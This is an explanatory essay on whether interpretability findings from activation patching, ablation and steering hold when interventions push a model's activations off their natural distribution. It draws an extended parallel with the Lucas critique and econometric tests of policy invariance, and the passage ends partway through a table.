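# Do Interpretability Findings Hold When Interventions Leave a Model's Natural Activations?

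## Activation patching, steering and the activations a model produces unaided

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. For example, researchers might want to know which parts of a language model register that a noun is plural, and how that information reaches the part that picks a verb. They can inspect every number inside the network, but interpreting those numbers is hard. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares a large network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact, but notes that in a network, unlike in those systems, an experimenter can set any variable to any exact value. In the field's main experiments, a researcher overwrites some internal numbers, lets the rest of the network run, and observes the effect on the output.

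Exact control lets the experimenter put the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common methods often do this. A successful intervention may then show what the network can be made to do without showing how it normally works. Economists have argued since the 1930s over the similar question of whether a relationship estimated under one policy still holds when the policy changes.

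### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea.

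Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. These components read from the residual stream and add their output to it. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that early components write a feature into a few directions of the stream and later layers read it from there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

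An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. It can be the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one attention head, or the value of one neuron. Pythia-1b, a small open model used in the example below, has 16 layers with 8 heads each and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide.

### One patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run, or with a fixed value. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used it to find out how pythia-1b makes verbs agree with their subjects. Take the prompts "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". They differ in one word and line up position by position. The experiment then goes like this:

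1. Run the model on the plural prompt (the source) and store one activation. Here it is the output of L13 H7, which is head 7 in layer 13, at the last token, "cabinet".
2. Run the model on the singular prompt (the base), untouched, and record the logits for "is" and "are".
3. Run the singular prompt again, but overwrite the output of L13 H7 at "cabinet" with the stored plural value. Everything before that point computes as usual. Everything after it works with the changed value.
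4. Compare the logits from the last two runs.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here logit("is") − logit("are"). It equals the difference of the two log-probabilities, since the normalising term cancels. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to raw probability because components add their outputs together, so each contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, test both agreement and pronoun prompts ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she"). They call an intervention successful when the sign of the logit difference comes to match the source prompt.

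Yao and colleagues averaged over 192 pairs of this form, such as "The guard near the doctors", with the singular sentence as the base in some and the plural in others. Untouched, the model favours the base sentence's own verb by +3.48, which makes that verb about 32 times as probable as its rival. Changing the noun itself moves the figure to −3.48. Overwriting L13 H7 alone moves it to −1.25, so on average the verb flips. As a share of the whole distance that is

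(3.48 − (−1.25)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 68%.

One head out of 128 therefore accounts for about two thirds of the effect of changing the noun.

Researchers also patch in the opposite direction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs: a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, and the corrupted prompt with a single clean activation restored. The score is the share of the clean logit difference that the patch restores, usually between 0 and 1. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) used a score of this kind to compare agreement across languages, as part of a project covering 29 languages.

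Restoring a behaviour by patching in an activation shows that the activation is sufficient for it, while breaking the behaviour shows that the activation is necessary. If an output requires two components at once, restoring only one does nothing, but breaking either one ruins the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the output back, and breaking one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch that simply damages the model moves the logit difference towards zero, because it flattens all the model's preferences. A fall from +3.48 to near zero is therefore ambiguous, while a move past zero to −1.25 is harder to attribute to damage.

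Researchers usually use experiments like this to identify a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to carry out a task. Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit has ten neurons at the subject noun, the head L13 H7, and eight neurons at the last position. Swapping all of these between paired sentences covers 83% of the distance.

### Ablation, steering and other tools

Ablation knocks a component out, much as a lesion study in neuroscience looks at what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. The variants differ in what goes into the gap:

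- Zero ablation inserts zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation, so this can be an arbitrary choice.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average over a dataset. Doing this to L13 H7 cut the agreement figure from +3.48 to +1.15.
- Resample ablation inserts the value from a different input. The swap of "key" and "keys" above is a case in which the experimenter picks that input with care.

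An average can itself be an unusual value. One neuron in the agreement circuit averages −0.06 on sentences with singular subjects and 2.88 on those with plural subjects, so its mean over a balanced set is about 1.4, which is typical of neither. Resampling at least inserts a value the model has actually produced, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching from a corrupted prompt tends to disturb the model less than the other ablations do. Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts either by swapping words or by adding random noise to the word vectors, and the two methods identified different heads as important in the same model. They suspect the noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms.

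Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. The activation h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched Google's Gemma 2B model and found that head 7 of layer 13 carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. They took the direction along which that head's output varied most over English sentences. Adding a multiple of it to the head's output turned singular verbs plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. The formula doesn't limit α, and some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as fifteen, according to Grant and colleagues.

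Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in activation space to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. It applies an invertible matrix W to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between a source and a target, and transforms back:

ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_target + D W h_source]

Here I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros elsewhere. Training changes W but not the model's weights. When W is a rotation and D picks out a single direction v of length one, the formula simplifies to ĥ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v, which is steering along v with a strength that depends on the two inputs.

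Yao and colleagues trained DAS on the 256-dimensional output of head L13 H7. Swapping the one learned direction lowered the agreement figure to −1.50, slightly further than swapping the entire head did. Swapping the other 255 directions raised it slightly, to +3.71, so the rest of the head seems to have a weak opposite effect. However, training selects the direction for its effect on the output, so a high score does not establish whether the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

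A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, matches one recognisable concept. Training finds patterns in activations without testing their effects, and Grant and colleagues observe that researchers often use interventions as the final check on whether a feature is meaningful. The approximation differs slightly from the original activation, so putting it back into the model is also an intervention.

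A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe for grammatical number might compute w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, and classify the result as "plural" when it is positive. A probe does not change the activations, so it cannot move them outside the range the model produces naturally. For the same reason, it cannot show that the model uses the property.

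### The natural distribution and what lies outside it

The natural distribution is the set of activations a model produces on ordinary inputs without intervention, together with their frequencies. It is defined relative to a stated set of inputs, because an activation that never occurs on short agreement sentences may be common on legal contracts or computer code. An off-manifold activation lies outside the region the natural distribution occupies. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface, but this literature uses the word loosely.

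Checking each value separately can miss an unnatural activation. For example, two neurons in layer 9 of pythia-1b average about −0.1 each at singular nouns, and about 3.6 and 1.2 at plural nouns. Patching only the first neuron from a plural noun into a singular one would give values of about 3.6 and −0.1. Each value is ordinary for its neuron, but the two neurons normally rise together, so few if any nouns are likely to produce this combination.

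How far out such a point lies depends on how strong the correlation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers one way to measure it. The library collects activations from unmodified runs on a chosen set of inputs, fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a:

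D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Suppose two coordinates are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.95. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) are both typical, with a Mahalanobis distance D of 1.5 from the mean. Replacing the first point's first coordinate with the second's gives (−1.5, 1.5), where D = 9.5. A point at least that far out would turn up about three times in 10²⁰ draws. Grant and colleagues prove a more general result: for almost any region except a box whose sides line up with the axes, enough coordinate swaps between points inside the region will produce a point outside it.

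*reward-lens* flags activations with D above 2 by default. The cut-off has to grow with the number of coordinates, because D² equals that number on average. An ordinary activation with 2,048 coordinates would have a D of about 45. The Gaussian is also only an approximation, and a poor one where activations form separate clusters, as those for singular and plural nouns do here.

Swapping a whole component can also create unnatural activations. The output of L13 H7 on "The keys to the cabinet" is natural by itself, but in the patched run it is added to a residual stream shaped by the singular noun, and a weaker head in layer 15 still adds the singular signal. Later layers then receive plural and singular signals together, a combination that a normal sentence would rarely if ever produce. This does not necessarily invalidate the experiment, because a change in a direction that later layers do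 not use has no effect on the output. Whether it is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Three ways for a finding to survive

The claim that attention head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number can be read as a claim about how the model works on natural inputs. Under Liu and Chen's test for this reading, an intervention fails to support the claim if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output. The verb may switch between singular and plural as predicted even though the claim is wrong, because the altered activation has triggered some other part of the network.

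The same sentence can also be read as a prediction about a different intervention. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested such a prediction by using patching to find a head and then steering that head, which flipped the verb. In pythia-1b, the swap, the mean ablation and the one-direction DAS swap of L13 H7 give 68%, 67% and 71%, each on its own scale. That agreement is reassuring, but less so than three independent results would be, because all three interventions act on the same head and may disturb later layers in similar ways. A reliable prediction is enough for someone who only wants to control a model's output, whatever the model does unaided.

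Lastly, the finding may not hold on new inputs or in a later version of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used to obtain it. Some results do extend further. The direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà took from English sentences also flipped Spanish verbs. Swapping the pythia-1b circuit covers 83% of the distance on the original sentences, and between 81% and 88% when the sentence gains an adjective or two or an opening phrase. The share drops to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still assigns the right verb a higher probability there, so something outside the circuit must be contributing more. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuit's last neurons may be specific to predictions made straight after a noun phrase.

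Further training can also invalidate a finding. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, pythia-1b already chose the right verbs for 99% of pairs, and its leading head was L15 H7. By the end of training, its accuracy was 95%, the leading head was L13 H7, and the score of L15 H7 had fallen from 49% to 4%. A correct description of the early model would have been wrong about the finished one, even though the model's behaviour had changed little.

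## Lucas's argument that estimated relationships shift when policy changes

In pythia-1b, the mechanism behind verb agreement changed during training while the model still mostly produced the correct verb forms. Economists face a harder version of this problem because they can seldom experiment and see an economy's behaviour only under the policies that governments chose. In 1976, Robert Lucas gave the best-known argument against relying on patterns observed under past policies once the policy changes, but earlier economists had anticipated much of it.

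### Autonomy

In work for the League of Nations in the 1930s, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen fitted a system of equations to economic statistics and presented the result as a test of theories of the business cycle (the swing between boom and recession). Frisch (1938), in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, praised the work as perhaps the most important recent advance in the field, but denied that it tested those theories. An equation that fits past data need not be one of the relations that a theory describes, and Frisch thought Tinbergen had more or less assumed that his were.

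Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrated the difference with a car. Someone who drives on a flat, dry road and records the top speed at each position of the gas pedal will get a curve accurate enough to drive by. But the curve holds only while every working part of the car stays the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, which describe parts of the mechanism, still hold when other parts change. Haavelmo therefore described these laws as having a great deal of autonomy, and the pedal curve as having very little.

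The formal definition starts from Ω, the class of all structures (systems of equations) that might describe the economy in some conceivable situation. Ω_A contains the structures in which a relation A holds. The larger Ω_A is compared with Ω, the more autonomous A is. Haavelmo calls a relation confluent if it comes from combining several others. Because it depends on all of them, it is never more autonomous than any one of them and is usually less so. According to a discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans used "autonomous" in a related sense, for a relation that can be taken out of one model and inserted into another.

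Haavelmo's model of banks shows how badly a confluent relation can mislead. Households save an amount S, firms invest an amount I using bank loans, and the banks set an interest rate ρ. At a "normal" rate ρ*, investment equals saving. In slightly simplified notation, with a and k positive and P for the price level:

I − S = −a(ρ − ρ*)

dP/dt = k(I − S)

Lending in excess of saving pushes prices up, so an interest rate above normal brings them down. Now suppose that for some years the banks protect their reserves by raising the rate whenever lending runs ahead of saving, and lowering it in the opposite case:

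dρ/dt = c(I − S), and therefore dP/dt = (k/c) dρ/dt

In data from those years, prices and interest rates rise and fall together, and the relation fits perfectly. An adviser who took it for the effect of interest rates on prices would recommend a rate cut to fight inflation, but in this model a cut below the normal rate causes inflation. Haavelmo stresses that no formal method will reveal this mistake, because another model could produce an equation of the same form that does hold under a new policy. To detect it, one has to know or assume something about how the economy works.

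In this example, the new policy replaces only the banks' equation, and households and firms respond to interest rates as they did before. In Lucas's argument, the equations for households and firms change as well.

Haavelmo also distinguishes potential influence from factual influence. A factor's potential influence is how much the outcome would change if the factor moved. Its factual influence is how much of the variation in a particular dataset it accounts for. A factor that never moves in the data has no factual influence there, however large its potential influence. For example, a neuron that has the same value on every ordinary sentence explains none of the differences in the model's output between those sentences, yet forcing it to another value might change the output a lot. Patching measures potential influence. It is evidence about factual influence only if the change it makes resembles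 variation that occurs on natural inputs.

### Structural for which changes?

Highly autonomous relations are hard to find, but some policy questions don't require a full set of them. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, credits this point to Jacob Marschak in 1953. Many questions require only certain combinations of parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, and these combinations are often much easier to estimate than the individual parameters.

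The bank model illustrates this. Combining its first two equations gives dP/dt = −ka(ρ − ρ*). To predict what happens to prices when the banks hold the rate one point above normal, one needs only the product ka. If ka is 2, the prediction is the same whether k = 1 and a = 2 or k = 4 and a = 0.5. Price controls would change k, so the old product would no longer apply. If nobody plans to change the banks' behaviour, even the confluent relation between prices and interest rates is good enough for forecasting.

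Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 paper, which Heckman considers the clearest statement of the idea, defines a relationship as structural if it stays the same under a class of policy interventions. Such a relationship supports valid forecasts for policies in that class. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) adds that the class need not include all interventions, and that "structural" does not imply any particular functional form or estimation method. A claim that a relationship is structural is therefore incomplete unless it names the class. The link between lending and prices in the bank model is structural for changes in interest policy but not for price controls. Similarly, a claim about an attention head might hold when researchers swap its output between paired sentences but fail when they multiply that output by fifteen.

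Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, finds that Frisch's concepts of autonomy and confluence both later disappeared from the textbooks, and relates this to how textbooks equate a theoretical model with the correct structural one.

### Why the parameters depend on policy

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models to compare policies. The models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), set out the framework behind such calculations:

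y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy, x contains policy and other outside influences, and ε is a random shock. Economists choose the form of the function F in advance and estimate the parameters θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they insert its planned values into x and run the equation forward. This assumes that F and θ stay the same however x changes.

Lucas objected that θ reflects the decision rules of people and firms. How much they save, produce or invest depends on what they expect, and sensible expectations depend on how the government behaves. When the government starts choosing x in a new way, people who forecast sensibly will change how they forecast, and so will respond differently to the same income or price. Holding θ fixed assumes that they keep forecasting as before. Lucas therefore wrote θ(λ) in place of θ, where λ stands for the parameters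 of the policy rule.

Lucas's easiest example is household spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, households spend a constant fraction of their permanent income, roughly the steady income they can expect over the long run. They estimate it from what they have earned so far. Suppose that in making this estimate, a household gives each year's income 0.6 times the weight it gives the following year's, and that it values income a year from now at 0.95 times the same amount today. An economist could describe its spending very well with an equation that uses only current and past income.

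The government then announces a permanent yearly payment. Because the household knows the payment is permanent, it immediately raises its spending by the usual fraction of the whole payment. The fitted equation treats the payment like any other rise in income, which might be temporary. It predicts 43% of the true effect in the first year (1 − 0.95 × 0.6), 66% in the second and 93% in the fifth. The error fades in this case, but Lucas shows that it can persist if the payment grows over time.

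Lucas's summary is that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", but his examples support a slightly weaker claim. If the government pays out random supplements that average zero, the old equation still predicts average spending correctly and is wrong only about how much spending varies. Whether the shift matters depends on the policy and on the quantity one wants to predict.

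### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas used a model in which inflation brings no lasting gain to derive a version of the curve with output in place of unemployment.

Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. All quantities are logarithms, so small differences are approximately percentage changes. The price in market i is p_i = p + z_i, where p is the general level and z_i reflects local demand. From past experience everyone expects p to equal p̄, with variance σ². The local part z_i has mean zero and variance τ². Sellers want to produce more when their own price is high relative to other prices, and have no reason to do so when all prices rise together. Output in market i is therefore

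y_i = ȳ + β(p_i − E[p | p_i])

where ȳ is normal output, β is the strength of the response, and E[p | p_i] is the seller's best estimate of the general level.

A seller who meets a surprisingly high price has to guess how much of the surprise is general and how much is local. When both parts follow normal distributions, the best guess divides the surprise in proportion to the variances:

E[p | p_i] = p̄ + [σ²/(σ² + τ²)](p_i − p̄)

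The remainder, which the seller takes to be local, is θ(p_i − p̄), with θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²). In this example θ is a single number. Substituting it into the output equation and averaging over many markets, so that the local parts cancel, gives

y = ȳ + θβ(p − p̄)

Output rises above normal only when prices are higher than people expected.

If β, τ² and σ² all equal 1, sellers attribute half of any price surprise to their own market, and the slope θβ is 0.5. If policy then makes the general price level more erratic, raising σ² to 9, they attribute only a tenth to their own market, and the slope falls to 0.1. An unexpected 2% rise in prices now raises output by 0.2% instead of 1%, although technology and preferences have not changed.

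A steady rise in inflation works differently. Suppose inflation varies unpredictably around an average π that everyone knows. The expected price level is then last period's level plus π, and

y_t = ȳ + θβ(Δp_t − π)

where Δp_t is inflation. With π = 2% and a slope of 0.5, an economist will find that output equals ȳ − 1 + 0.5Δp_t, in percentage terms, and the relationship will look stable for as long as policy stays the same. According to this curve, 4% inflation should keep output 1% above normal. If the government raises inflation to 4% without warning, output does rise by 1% at first. But once sellers expect 4%, the constant falls from −1 to −2, and output is 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0% above normal. The country has twice the inflation and no extra output. The slope has not moved at all; the whole error comes from the constant. Lucas observed something similar in the inflation of the time, whose initial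 phase the fitted curves had roughly forecast, but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

Economists had tried to check for a permanent trade-off by adding past inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients. This does not solve the problem. If inflation is persistent, with Δp_t = φΔp_{t−1} + ε_t and π now the mean of ε_t, the model gives

y_t = ȳ + θβ(Δp_t − φΔp_{t−1} − π)

The inflation coefficients sum to θβ(1 − φ). With a slope of 0.5 and φ = 0.8, the sum is 0.1, so an economist would report a permanent output gain of 0.1% for each point of inflation. The model has no such gain, because when people know that average inflation has risen, their expectations rise by the same amount.

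Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, since it depends on things like how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas also saw no reason for τ² to vary with policies that affect total demand. Both are assumptions about the economy of the kind Haavelmo thought unavoidable. Under these assumptions, β and τ² are structural for changes in π and σ², but a subsidy for warehouses could still change β.

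### A temporary tax credit

The tax credit example suggests how large the error can be. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment, and governments often want it to be temporary so that firms buy sooner during a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such policies in work that Lucas considered among the best conditional forecasting, but their method implicitly treated every tax change as permanent.

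Lucas used their figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation. Take a credit of 10%, a size chosen here for illustration that does not affect the ratios. A machine costs 1 without the credit and 0.90 with it. After a year 85% of the machine is left, and its value depends on what new machines cost by then. Leaving aside the tax on profits, which does not affect the ratios either, the cost of using a machine for a year is

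1.14 × (price now) − 0.85 × (expected price next year)

| How the credit works | Yearly cost when off | Yearly cost when on | Fall in cost | Compared with permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected, then permanent | 0.290 | 0.261 | 0.029 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.307 | 0.176 | 0.131 | 4.5 |
| On and off in alternate years | 0.375 | 0.176 | 0.199 | 6.9 |

Desired equipment in this model rises in proportion to the fall in cost. Treating the credit as permanent therefore understates its effect by a factor of about 7 in the extreme case and 4.5 in the more realistic one. A firm that buys during a temporary credit pays the reduced price and owns a machine that will be worth the full price next year. Firms also delay buying while the credit is off because they expect it to return, so purchases jump more when it does.

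These ratios are rough. In the model, firms adjust their equipment fully within one year. Lucas thought a more realistic delay would probably make the 4.5 somewhat smaller, though the true effect could still be several times the standard estimate. Estimating the effect of the actual American credit of 1962 would also require knowing what rule firms believed the government was following, which is hard to establish because the policy was new.

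### Why good forecasts are not enough

Lucas accepted that the large models forecast well over short periods. This would be good evidence for their policy simulations if F and θ were fixed, because the same small shocks would limit the errors in both the forecasts and the simulations. But forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They rarely used the available data from 1929 to 1946, which should have made their estimates more precise. They also refitted their equations often and adjusted the constants when recent errors had all gone in one direction.

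Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed a model closer to this practice, in which θ drifts randomly from one period to the next. If each yearly step has a standard deviation of 0.1, the uncertainty about θ is 0.1 after one year and 1 after a hundred, and it grows without limit. Someone who re-estimates θ every year can therefore forecast the next year well but still be unable to forecast the economy in the long run.

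The Phillips curve example shows the same problem without any random drift. While average inflation stays at 2%, the fitted curve y = ȳ − 1 + 0.5Δp and the full equation y = ȳ + 0.5(Δp − π) give the same forecasts, so forecasting success under that policy can't favour one over the other. At a steady 4%, their forecasts differ by 1% of output. Telling them apart requires either data from a period with a different policy or a reason to believe one account of how sellers behave.

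Lucas concluded that simulations with the existing models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the consequences of alternative policies. His examples support a weaker conclusion. The household equation, for instance, captured 93% of the effect of a permanent payment by the fifth year. Lucas's argument shows that a model's forecasting record can't establish that its policy simulations are reliable. It doesn't show how large the errors are in real economies, which economists later tried to test.

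Lucas proposed estimating how θ depends on the policy rule. This might work if the government follows a rule that people know and understand. If it acts without an announced pattern, people learn about the change slowly and unevenly, and economists cannot predict how θ will move. Even when the rule is known, economists still have to find the deeper parameters that stay fixed when policy changes. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, reviewed decades of attempts and called the record "at best, mixed", because economic data had not yielded many stable structural parameters.

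## How economists tested the argument, and what carries over to neural networks

Economists have tried for decades to measure how much policy changes alter estimated relationships in real economies. Many found relationships that held up surprisingly well, but others replied that the tests were too weak to detect a failure. Both the findings and the objection are relevant to experiments on neural networks, although networks differ from economies in important ways.

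### Super exogeneity

Most of these tests examine super exogeneity, which Engle, Hendry and Richard (1983) defined in *Exogeneity*. A relationship between an outcome and a policy variable has this property if it stays constant when the process generating the policy variable changes.

Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, work out what this requires when the variables follow normal distributions. Let x be a policy variable, such as an interest rate, and y an outcome, such as the amount of money people hold. Let m be the value of x that people expect from what they already know. In simplified notation, suppose that their average behaviour depends on this expectation:

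E[y] = α + βm

A statistician who can't observe m regresses y on x instead. Write γ for the slope cov(x, y)/var(x), measured around the expected values. Then

E[y | x] = α + βm + γ(x − m) = α + γx + (β − γ)m

If β = γ, people respond equally to expected and unexpected changes, and m drops out of the regression. Otherwise the constant contains m, so it changes whenever policymakers change the average level of x. Lucas's Phillips curve has β = 0 and γ = 0.5, which is why its constant fell from −1 to −2 when expected inflation rose from 2% to 4%.

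When β = γ, x is weakly exogenous, meaning that one can estimate β without modelling how policymakers choose x. Super exogeneity adds a second condition. Let φ₁ contain the parameters of behaviour given x, and φ₂ the parameters of the process that generates x. Then

∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0 for every φ₂ in a class C of interventions

Hendry and Santos point out that no real process could be invariant to every possible change, so the definition has to be limited to changes in the class C. Hurwicz had qualified the word "structural" in the same way.

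### The Engle–Hendry test

In 1993 Engle and Hendry published a test of this property. Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts x from earlier information. Save the prediction m̂, the surprise x − m̂, and an estimate v̂ of the variance of the surprises, which may change over time.
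2. Fit a second model that explains y by x and any other relevant variables.
3. Add the surprise x − m̂ to the second model. Its coefficient estimates γ − β, so a value clearly different from zero means that x is not weakly exogenous.
4. Add the terms m̂², m̂v̂ and v̂ as well. They arise from letting β vary with the mean and variance of x. If they help to explain y, people's response depends on the policy.

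A simpler version of the test uses a dummy variable that equals 0 before a known policy change and 1 afterwards. Under super exogeneity, the dummy should matter in the model for x but add nothing to the model for y once x is included. Both results are necessary, because a stable equation for y is no evidence of super exogeneity if policy never changed.

Karimova and colleagues applied the simpler version to American money demand between 1990 and 2015. Their dummy switches on after 2008, when the Federal Reserve began buying bonds on a large scale. They modeled the amount of money people held using wealth, national income and the interest rate on Treasury bills. The surprises in these variables had t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 1.56, −1.64 and 0.06, so the researchers did not reject weak exogeneity. The dummy helped explain all three variables, but it also had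 a t-statistic of 1.80 in the money demand equation, so they rejected super exogeneity, as Lucas would have predicted.

This is fairly weak support. A t-statistic of 1.80 is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%, and the same researchers found in a separate check that the regression was stable over the whole period. The dummy would also pick up anything else that changed after 2008, such as greater demand for safe assets after the financial crisis.

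### Few failures found

Most earlier studies had not supported the Lucas critique. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, built a database of all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence in each. Virtually none offered empirical support for the critique. Their own example, a model of money demand in Britain, passed tests of super exogeneity, and they reported similar results from many other studies.

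*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how the economists whose models Lucas had attacked tried to test the effects of changes in policy regime. They generally concluded that his argument did not explain why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. One of these economists, Lawrence Klein, wanted to study empirically how people form expectations, whereas Lucas's allies assumed that people forecast rationally.

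But a test that finds no failure is informative only if it would probably have found one had it existed. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this for the super exogeneity test by simulating an economy in which the critique was quantitatively important and applying the test to the simulated data. In samples as small as those economists usually have, the test couldn't detect the problem.

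Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, ran a similar check on a different model. In their simulated economy, the central bank responds weakly to inflation at first and then strongly, as the Federal Reserve did from around 1980. They generated 20,000 artificial histories, each with 82 quarters before the change and 61 after it. The standard stability test, set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, detected the real change in the output and inflation equations at most 10% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate.

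The test did badly partly because it assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the policy change. In the simulations, the new policy also made the economy less volatile, which cut the variance of these errors by more than half. Allowing for this raised the detection rate about fivefold. Lubik and Surico made the same correction with actual American data and overturned the earlier finding that the equations were stable.

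Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, gives another explanation for the apparent stability, that the relationships really did move very little. This could happen if policy changed little, or if behaviour depends only weakly on policy. One of the paper's models has a formula for the coefficient linking output in one quarter to output in the quarter before. Suppose the central bank raises its response to inflation from 1.1 to 2.5 and its response to output from 0.5 to 1, roughly the size of the changes economists have estimated for the United States. The coefficient then falls from 0.65 to 0.37 if expectations dominate people's decisions, but only from 0.92 to 0.88 if expectations have a more moderate weight. An economist with a few decades of noisy data would struggle to notice the smaller change, and could probably ignore it.

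Rudebusch also criticised Lindé's simulated economy for failing to reproduce how real economies move over time. So the tests' low power mostly means that the many reports of stability are weaker evidence than Ericsson and Irons thought, and doesn't establish that there were large failures to find.

### Shifts that tests can detect

According to Hendry and Santos, Carlo Favero and Hendry had concluded in 1992 that tests can detect a failure of the kind Lucas described only if the mean of some variable shifts. A model with one variable shows why:

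x_t = m + π(x_{t−1} − m) + noise

Here m is the long-run mean and π measures persistence. If π changes to π*, forecasts from the old equation miss by (π* − π)(x_{t−1} − m), plus noise. These errors vary in sign and average zero. If m changes to m*, every forecast misses by (1 − π)(m* − m) in the same direction, so the errors quickly add up to clear evidence of the change.

Hendry and Santos simulated both cases with two variables and 100 observations. In the first case, they changed every coefficient after observation 75, moving the constants by at least 100 standard deviations of the noise, but chose new values that kept the long-run means the same. A test at the 1% level detected the change less than 13% of the time. In the second case, they moved only the constants, by five standard deviations, which shifted the means. The test detected this change almost every time, even when it lasted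 only one period.

### Modest interventions

Before changing a policy, policymakers need to know whether the change is likely to invalidate their model. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, proposed a way to judge this. They call a policy change modest if its effects stay within their normal historical variation, because people then have little reason to think the government has changed how it behaves.

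Suppose a model gives C_s as the effect of a one-unit policy shock after s months, where one unit is the standard deviation of a normal monthly shock. For a planned series of shocks ε over K months, the modesty statistic is

Z = (Σ C_s ε_{T+K−s}) / √(Σ C_s²), with s running from 0 to K − 1

The numerator is the predicted total effect if people's beliefs about policy do not change. The denominator is the standard deviation of that effect when shocks arrive at random, as they normally do. Leeper and Zha treat absolute values of the ratio near or above 2 as a warning.

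They tested the statistic on a simulated economy in which money growth switches between a low and a high regime. People see how fast money grows but not which regime produced it, and they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The statistic uses only the direct effect of a policy, but the simulation also gives the effect that comes through changed beliefs, which an ordinary model would miss. The figures below are for output after four years, in standard deviations of the direct effect.

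| Policy shocks | Regimes | Modesty statistic | Effect through beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 in each of 48 months | far apart | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 0.33 in each of 48 months | far apart | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 in each of 4 months, then none | far apart | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.67 in each of 48 months | closer, based on US data | 3.32 | −0.06 |

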